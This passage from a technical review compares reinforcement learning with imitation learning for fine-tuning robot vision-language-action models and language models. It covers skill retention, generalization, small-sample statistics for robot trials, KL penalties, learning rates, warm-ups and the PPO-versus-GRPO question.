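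They also tested Pi-0.5 on this task with new kinds of objects, and with the gripper initially shifted by 5 centimeters and rotated by 30 degrees. The policy trained only on real demonstrations did much worse under both changes. Adding simulated demonstrations helped, but the RL-trained policy had the highest success rate and the smallest drop under both changes.

More varied images don't seem to explain RL's benefit. When Shi and colleagues used a video model to create 1,000 visual variations of the real demonstrations, imitation reached 67.2 percent in the ordinary test, below the 71.9 percent for the original demonstrations alone.

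Shi and colleagues compared their method with imitation of RL rollouts on two tasks, using Pi-0.5. For putting an object in a bowl, they trained an expert with RL in simulation, recorded 2,000 of its trajectories and mixed them with the real demonstrations. For opening the drawer, they recorded 160,000 simulation steps from an RL-trained policy, roughly as much simulated experience as their own method used. The table shows success rates on the physical robot, in percent.

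| Training | Object in bowl | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation with MimicGen demonstrations | 68.8 | 10 |
| Imitation with RL rollouts | 75.0 | 20 |
| Direct RL | 81.3 | 65 |

Imitating the RL rollouts produced half as much improvement as direct RL on the first task and less than a fifth as much on the second. The drawer result is the best evidence in these studies that recordings of a good RL policy can't replace RL.

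The experiment doesn't fully isolate the learning rule, however. Direct RL keeps collecting new data as the policy changes, so it trains on the learner's current mistakes, while the recordings come from another policy and stay fixed. Xiao and colleagues' cube experiment suggests that this difference could matter a lot. Shi and colleagues didn't try recordings that begin with the learner's mistakes, which might have closed more of the gap. The gap on the first task is also small, and they evaluated that imitation baseline in only one session.

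### Learning from labeled good and bad actions

In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence use a method between imitation and RL called RECAP. A VLA attempts a task, and a person labels each attempt as a success or failure, sometimes taking over to correct a mistake. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure. Comparing its predictions before and after an action estimates that action's advantage.

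RECAP adds the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the policy's input, depending on whether this advantage exceeds a threshold, and trains the policy to predict the recorded action. It doesn't use the advantage as a weight in a policy gradient. Human corrections always get the positive label. When the robot is working, RECAP sets the label to "positive", so the policy produces the kind of action it has learned to associate with better outcomes.

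In the earlier example with three grasps, the two that worked would get the positive label. A policy that learned the labeled data perfectly would choose between them in the same proportions as the base policy, which makes it the closest successful policy in the theorem from *RL's Razor*. But RECAP trains on a mix of demonstrations, corrections and attempts by older policies, so its target is close to the behavior in that mixture, which may differ from what the pretrained VLA would do.

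Unlike on-policy gradient methods, RECAP can reuse all the old data, and it trains the flow-matching head with the ordinary imitation loss, which doesn't require action probabilities. It also learns from bad actions without having to make them less likely, because it gives them a different label.

Amin and colleagues collect a batch of attempts, retrain and repeat. They start each retraining from the pretrained model instead of the latest version, which they found useful for avoiding drift. This should keep changes from accumulating over many rounds, but each specialist still trains on a single target task and could lose other skills.

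Robots trained with RECAP folded laundry, made espresso and assembled boxes. RECAP more than doubled the number of successes per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model fine-tuned on demonstrations. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without human corrections increased successes per hour by 50 percent.

RECAP also did much better than a version of PPO trained on the same data. But PPO is designed to learn from fresh attempts by the current policy, so this comparison is weak evidence of how on-policy PPO would have done. The robot folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption, but this does not show which kind of training generalizes better because there was no imitation-trained policy in the same home for comparison.

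### Few tests of earlier skills

RL directly on a physical robot can now be fast. In *EXPO-FT*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) report 30 successes in 30 attempts on every task they evaluated, after an average of 19.1 minutes of robot data. The tasks included striking a pool ball into a pocket and putting a flower in a wine bottle. But success on a new task is not evidence that a policy has kept its old skills. In simulation, Hu and colleagues' imitation policy learned each new task well but forgot most of the earlier ones.

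| Study | Training | Changed conditions on hardware | Other earlier tasks tested on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Imitation of RL data | Connectors, object and background | No |
| Xiao and colleagues | Imitation of RL data | Clutter and cube color | No |
| Shi and colleagues | RL in simulation with real demonstrations | Objects and starting poses | No |
| Amin and colleagues | Labeled good and bad actions | New home and laundry, no baseline | None in the main experiments |
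| Dong and colleagues | RL on the robot | Varied starting states | None mentioned in the abstract |

There are a few exceptions elsewhere. Guo and colleagues found that performance on the original tasks stayed stable on their physical arm, but their method, iRe-VLA, also retrains on the old demonstrations. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* reports severe forgetting when a VLA learns from a stream of real demonstrations by plain sequential imitation. With the paper's best training recipe, the VLA learned ten tasks without severe forgetting. These results broadly agree with the simulations, but no published study appears to have fine-tuned the same VLA by RL and by imitation and then tested both policies' other skills on a physical robot.

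*VLRLA* (2026) describes a way to avoid the problem during deployment. The policy receives a record of its recent attempts and rewards as input, and its weights don't change. Clearing the record should therefore restore the original behavior. The method improved success on physical robots, including on some unseen tasks.

### What 20 attempts can show

Testing a physical robot's earlier skills takes a lot of work because someone has to reset the scene, watch the robot and judge the result. Every old task adds to this work, so researchers often run only about 20 attempts per task, which leaves a lot of uncertainty in the results.

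Suppose a policy succeeds in 16 of 20 attempts. If its true success rate were 56 percent, it would have only a 2.5 percent chance of succeeding at least 16 times, and if the rate were 94 percent, it would have only a 2.5 percent chance of succeeding at most 16 times. The 95 percent interval therefore runs from 56 to 94 percent. The table gives this interval, known as the exact binomial or Clopper–Pearson interval, for several results.

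| Successes in 20 attempts | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 83–100% |
| 18 | 90% | 68–99% |
| 16 | 80% | 56–94% |
| 14 | 70% | 46–88% |
| 10 | 50% | 27–73% |

Measuring forgetting requires comparing two such uncertain rates. If a policy succeeds in 18 of 20 trials before fine-tuning and 14 of 20 afterwards, its measured success rate has fallen by 20 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 24 percent of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples. Successes would have to fall from 18 to 11, or by 35 points, for that probability to be below 5 percent.

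By the same test, Xu and colleagues' result on the assembly task is strong, while their result on pick-and-place is weak. If the policies were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one on assembly (20 successes versus 12) only 0.3 percent of the time, and one at least as large as that on pick-and-place (19 versus 16) 34 percent of the time.

Detecting smaller losses requires far more attempts. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in success rate from 90 to 80 percent on one task, researchers would need about 200 attempts before fine-tuning and 200 after it. Amin and colleagues allow up to 200 seconds for making an espresso, so 400 attempts could take 22 hours, not counting resets. The result would still apply to only one trained policy. Shi and colleagues, who evaluated a single policy per condition, note that estimating the variation between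 training runs would require training more policies.

Testing many old tasks a few times each is more practical. Ten attempts at each of 20 tasks would give a team 200 attempts per policy, enough to detect an average drop of about 10 points but not to identify which skills had worsened.

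## Agreement and disagreement with language-model findings

Testing a language model's old abilities is much easier than testing a robot's, because nobody has to reset a scene after each question. Researchers have therefore compared imitation and RL with a wider range of tests on language models than on robots. In these comparisons, imitation means training a model to reproduce written answers, and RL means rewarding the model's own answers when they are correct.

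### The language-model results

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or the arithmetic puzzle Countdown. They tested each model on the other two tasks and on one mathematics and two safety benchmarks. Imitating answers from a 70-billion-parameter model lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama's average accuracy on these other tests by 28 to 39 points, depending on the training task. Reinforcement learning with GRPO lowered it by at most 3.4 points and improved performance on two of the three training tasks more than imitation did.

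In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, on seven sets of questions about images, one after another. By the end, accuracy had fallen an average of 10.4 points from each task's peak with imitation and 2.3 points with GRPO.

Luo and colleagues object in *RL Forgets!* that those datasets were two to seven years older than the model, which may have seen similar material in pretraining. They instead trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on five recent datasets in sequence, covering medicine, navigation, geometry, puzzles and financial charts. With GRPO, average accuracy fell from 59.3 percent, measured right after training on each task, to 48.5 percent after all five. With imitation, it fell from 62.8 to 40.3 percent.

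In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) studied how models perform under changed conditions, not how much they forget. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama vision model on two tasks, using PPO for RL. In a card game, the model must combine four card values to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a street navigation task, the model learns to turn by compass direction, and the test requires "left" and "right" instead.

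The table shows percentages from all four studies. The navigation score is the share of individual steps that were correct.

| Test | Before | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues: card game in text, new rule | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Chu and colleagues: navigation in text, new directions | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Lai and colleagues: MMMU, college-level questions with images | 52.1 | 40.1 | 54.2 |
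| Lai and colleagues: MMLU-Pro, general knowledge | 47.5 | 30.6 | 48.3 |
| Luo and colleagues: average of eleven scores on outside benchmarks | 59.5 | 44.9 | 53.1 |
| Chen and colleagues: chat answers preferred to GPT-4's, after Countdown training | 41.6 | 0.0 | 42.0 |

The zero in the last row is probably due more to the model no longer following the answer format than to a loss of ability. The same goes for the near-zero object-recognition score of the vision-language model that Yu and colleagues trained on robot data.

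### Where the two fields agree

All of these comparisons favor RL, including those by Luo and colleagues. On their sequence, GRPO lost about half as much accuracy as imitation at each of three model sizes, from 2 to 8 billion parameters. Luo and colleagues dispute, with good evidence, the claim that RL's losses are negligible. Luo's and Lai's groups both tested the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL with GRPO. It lost 9.5 points on the five recent datasets and 0.2 on three of the older ones, so the disagreement must come from the tasks or the training settings.

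The language-model experiments also support the idea that on-policy data matters more than the RL loss. Chen and colleagues had a model imitate its own correct answers, collected once before training, and it still forgot a lot. When they collected new answers from the model at the start of each pass through the data, forgetting was mild or absent, and the model learned the new task about as well as with ordinary imitation. Imitating answers recorded during an RL run caused only slightly more forgetting than RL did.

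Imitation with fresh successes in each round would be easy to test on a VLA, since it needs no advantage estimates or action probabilities. Robot researchers have tried parts of this. Xiao and colleagues had Pi-0 imitate a fixed set of its own successes, and it did badly on trained and unseen tasks. Amin and colleagues' RECAP collects new attempts between rounds of training, but their main experiments didn't test earlier skills.

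The source of the demonstrations may affect generalization too. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) notes that small models trained to imitate a stronger model's answers can beat RL-trained ones at reasoning. Similarly, in RLDG, OpenVLA did better with an RL specialist's data than with human demonstrations. The 2026 paper also proposes filtering the data so that imitation generalizes better.

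Neither robotics researchers nor language-model researchers have found that RL needs an explicit KL penalty to retain skills. Hu et al. and Shenfeld et al. trained VLAs without one. Chen et al. got similar results with and without the penalty, except when they trained Llama models on instruction following. Lai et al. found that removing it lowered final average accuracy only from 60.0 to 59.5 percent.

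However, training without the penalty became unstable on three of Lai and colleagues' seven tasks, and they had to restart it several times from earlier checkpoints. The 59.5 percent therefore excludes the failed runs. When the model trained without the penalty reasoned before answering, it also scored only 74.2 percent on POPE, the test of whether an object is in a picture, compared with 86.6 percent for the original model. A penalty may be useful for stability even if it isn't the main protection against forgetting.

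Luo and colleagues found no consistent benefit from the penalty, which raised final accuracy from 48.5 to 52.2 percent with the 4-billion-parameter model but lowered it from 44.3 to 42.3 percent with the 2-billion-parameter model. This fits their argument that a penalty on new-task inputs doesn't directly constrain behavior on old ones.

Researchers in both fields have also found that training on all the tasks at once doesn't protect abilities outside the training set. When Lai and colleagues trained on all seven datasets together by imitation, accuracy on MMLU-Pro still fell by 14.3 points. Li and colleagues saw the same in LIBERO, where imitation on nine tasks together often reduced the success rate on the tenth to zero.

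Replay gave less consistent results. In a three-task sequence with a 3-billion-parameter model, Lai and colleagues mixed in 25 percent old data, which reduced forgetting under imitation only from 4.4 to 2.8 points. Forgetting under GRPO was 0.4 points. Liu, Kim and colleagues nearly eliminated forgetting in VLAs by drawing half of each batch from old tasks. The larger share of old data may explain much of this difference, though the models and tasks also differ.

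### RL without LoRA

The language-model results don't support a general rule that RL protects earlier skills only in combination with LoRA. Hu and colleagues' results might suggest such a rule, because their VLA forgot severely when they used RL to update all of its weights. But Lai and colleagues updated all the weights in both their imitation and RL runs, and the RL runs still caused little forgetting. Chu and colleagues also trained every component of their model, and Chen and colleagues don't mention LoRA in their training details.

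Model size is unlikely to explain the difference, since Lai and colleagues' main model and OpenVLA-OFT both have about 7 billion parameters. The learning rate is a more likely explanation. Hu and colleagues didn't lower it for full fine-tuning, while Lai and colleagues used a rate one-twentieth as high for RL and added a small KL penalty.

One result makes this explanation less certain. Chen and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001 for their two smallest models, five times Hu and colleagues' rate, yet average accuracy on other tests fell by no more than 1.6 points under GRPO. If those runs updated all the weights, a high learning rate alone isn't enough to cause severe forgetting. Tuning is still a more likely cause than embodiment.

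Learning rates also affect the comparison between RL and imitation. Lai and colleagues used a rate ten times as high for imitation as for RL, which could exaggerate the gap in forgetting. To check for this, Chen and colleagues lowered the rate for models imitating their own answers. This reduced forgetting, but the models then failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with five times as many passes through the data.

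### Mistakes that change what comes next

A robot that makes a mistake has to continue from the result, such as a can it has knocked over. This probably explains much of RL's advantage in Liu, Gao and colleagues' execution tests, where the RL policy had practiced recovering from its own mistakes.

Text generation is partly similar, because each word a model writes becomes part of its next input, and an early mistake can lead to others later in the answer. But the mistake doesn't change the question (in the card game, for example, the cards stay the same after a wrong equation), and the model can start the calculation again.

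The navigation task of Chu and colleagues resembles robotics less than it appears to, because the simulator moves to the next scene only after a correct action. A wrong turn never leaves the model on the wrong street, so the model had no chance to learn how to find its way back, and its improvement must have come from something else.

In the version with street images, RL raised per-step accuracy under the new directions from 35.7 to 45.0 percent, but neither RL nor imitation completed more than 1 percent of the routes. If each step independently succeeds 45 percent of the time, a ten-step route succeeds only 0.03 percent of the time. Robot studies usually report success on the whole task, so their results aren't comparable with these per-step accuracies.

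Chu and colleagues studied a form of error correction in which a checking program reports each wrong equation to the model, which then tries again with its earlier attempts in its input. RL improved accuracy under the new card rule by 0.48 points with one attempt, 2.15 with three, 2.99 with five and 5.99 with ten. They conclude that more checking helps RL generalize.

Part of this increase may occur only because a puzzle counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. Suppose training raises the chance of success per attempt from 2 to 3 percent, a gain of 1 percentage point. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success rises from 18 to 26 percent, a gain of 8 points, even though the model is no better at learning from its mistakes.

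They also trained a model to imitate sequences that included wrong answers and the checker's replies, but it still did worse under the new rule. Xiao and colleagues got a different result with Pi-0, which became much better at picking up a cube after training on recordings of recoveries. However, they tested recovery from the kinds of mistake in their recordings, whereas examples of corrected mistakes wouldn't teach a model that a king now counts as 13.

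This difference between the fields reflects embodiment, or more precisely, the lasting effects of a robot's actions. A language model that edits files would face a similar problem because its deletions also persist.

### The need for a warm-up

Chen et al. and Lai et al. started RL from models already trained to follow instructions. Such models can attempt almost any question, so some of their answers earn a reward from the start. A VLA in an unfamiliar scene may never succeed. OpenVLA-OFT, for example, never succeeded on LIBERO before its warm-up.

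Language models can also need a warm-up before RL. When Chu and colleagues skipped it in the card game, every RL run failed because the base model wrote long, unstructured replies and the program couldn't extract an answer to reward. The warm-up there mainly taught the format of an answer, while a robot's warm-up may also have to teach movements. Liu, Gao and colleagues found that RL on OpenVLA eventually reached similar returns with or without a warm-up, so the need varies among robot tasks too.

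Too much imitation training can also limit what a model gains from later RL. Chu and colleagues trained a navigation model by imitation until its per-step accuracy with the new directions was below 1 percent. RL couldn't restore that accuracy, and the model kept using the directions from training. Poyarkov and colleagues similarly found that in ManiSkill, PPO starting from a full imitation policy gained little robustness to disturbed positions.

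For robots, the warm-up also affects how much forgetting researchers measure. They usually compare the final policy with the policy they had after the warm-up, so they miss any skills lost during the warm-up. Suppose a pretrained policy opens drawers in 60 percent of attempts, a warm-up on another task reduces this to 40 percent, and RL leaves it there. The comparison would show no forgetting, even though the success rate has fallen by 20 percentage points since pretraining.

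Robot warm-ups are often short, but even a short one may cause forgetting. Li and colleagues' imitation policy lost the held-out LIBERO-Goal tasks almost as soon as training began. To measure all the forgetting a warm-up causes, researchers would have to test the policy beforehand on tasks it could already do. They can't use LIBERO for this if the model starts out unable to do any of its tasks.

The difference comes partly from embodiment, because internet text contains answers to many kinds of question but not the movements of a particular robot arm. The choice of starting model also contributes. The difference should shrink if robot pretraining covers more arms, cameras and scenes.

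### PPO, GRPO and retention

Liu and colleagues found that PPO consistently outperformed GRPO and that GRPO struggled to learn their pick-and-place task. Hu and colleagues used GRPO in all their main experiments, and their policies kept earlier skills. Their experiments include OpenVLA in ManiSkill, the same model and simulator that Liu and colleagues used. In that setup, success on the trained tasks rose by 19 points, so neither embodiment nor model size can explain the conflict.

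Much of the disagreement disappears when learning and retention are considered separately. Liu and colleagues compared how well the algorithms learned a new task, while Hu and colleagues measured what GRPO preserved and didn't compare it with PPO. GRPO could learn new tasks less well than PPO and still retain old skills.

It remains unclear why GRPO learned well in one study and badly in the other. Liu and colleagues formed each group from the attempts in all their parallel simulations. In their basic version, these attempts had different starting states, so an attempt could beat the group's average simply because its object was easier to reach. They also tried groups with the same starting state, so differences in starting state can't be the whole explanation. They hypothesize that GRPO's advantage estimates become unstable because each movement changes the state for the next one. They ran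 only two seeds per algorithm.

Hu and colleagues, by contrast, chose tasks that the base policy sometimes solved, which suits GRPO. In *RLinf-VLA*, PPO also led in ManiSkill, but by only about 7 points with OpenVLA. PPO probably has a real advantage on robot tasks, but the size of that advantage seems to depend on tuning, the starting policy and how researchers form GRPO's groups.

The language-model studies show that one algorithm can learn much less than another without forgetting more. Chen and colleagues compared GRPO with REINFORCE, an older policy-gradient method, which they used with rewards but no advantage estimate. On Countdown, the larger Llama improved by 60.4 points with GRPO and 7.5 with REINFORCE, and neither method reduced average accuracy on the other tests.

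The choice of algorithm can still affect retention, however. Lai and colleagues also tried ReMax, which compares each sampled answer with the model's most likely one. When the models reasoned before answering, accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell by 12.1 points with ReMax and rose by 0.8 with GRPO. Luo and colleagues found that GSPO, a relative of GRPO, led to more learning than GRPO on their sequence but also to larger losses, 14.1 points compared with 10.9. No published study appears to have compared how well PPO and GRPO preserve the earlier skills of the same VLA.

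### Related tasks and unrelated abilities

Language-model studies often test abilities that have little to do with the training task. For example, Chen and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic puzzles and then checked its responses to unsafe requests. Most robot studies test a close variant of the trained task, such as one with the same bowl in another place. In one of the few exceptions, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a robot policy on a task with a can and then tested it on drawers.

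Testing on closely related tasks can make RL look better than it is, since better grasping helps with all of them, and can make imitation look worse. Two tasks in the same scene give the policy nearly identical images but require different movements, so learning one can directly overwrite the other, while a skill used in a different scene might survive. The near-zero scores of imitation policies on held-out LIBERO tasks therefore don't show that imitation would erase unrelated skills to the same extent.

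The task sequence used by Luo and colleagues suggests what a harder robot test might find. With GRPO, their 4-billion-parameter language model improved from about 34 percent before training to 59 percent right after each task. Hu and colleagues' robot policy improved from 57 to 81 percent on LIBERO-Spatial. The language model then lost 11 points, while the robot policy lost almost nothing. Both had gained about 25 points, so the amount learned can't explain the difference. It may instead be because the robot policy used LoRA and its five tasks were much more alike than the language model's, which included medicine, navigation and financial charts.

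Prior familiarity with the tasks may also matter. Luo and colleagues chose recent datasets so that the model was less likely to know the answers, whereas the robot policies had often seen demonstrations from the benchmark during their warm-up. A closer robot equivalent would teach a policy wiping, folding, inserting and opening one after another, with objects and scenes outside the pretraining data. Hu and colleagues' RoboCasa sequence comes closest, but the policy learned too little there for its lack of forgetting to mean much.

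The choice of tests also helps explain why studies disagree about vision. Liu, Gao and colleagues found that RL and imitation kept similar shares of their success when the scenery changed, while Chu and colleagues found a large advantage for RL. In the card game with images, Chu and colleagues trained on black suits and tested on red ones. RL raised success from 23.6 to 41.2 percent, and imitation lowered it to 13.7 percent. In navigation, they trained in New York and tested in cities around the world. RL raised success from 16.7 to 77.8 percent, and imitation lowered it to 11.1 percent.

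The navigation result comes from only 18 routes, so RL's 77.8 percent is 14 successes, and imitation's fall from 16.7 to 11.1 percent is a difference of one route. In the card game, the RL reward penalized misreading the cards, which directly encouraged better vision, whereas Liu, Gao and colleagues' robot had no separate reward for recognizing anything. Imitation also learned the card game poorly from images of the training suits, and none of ten further runs with other settings showed sustained improvement beyond 30 percent. RL's lead on red suits may therefore reflect greater skill at the game as well as more robust vision.
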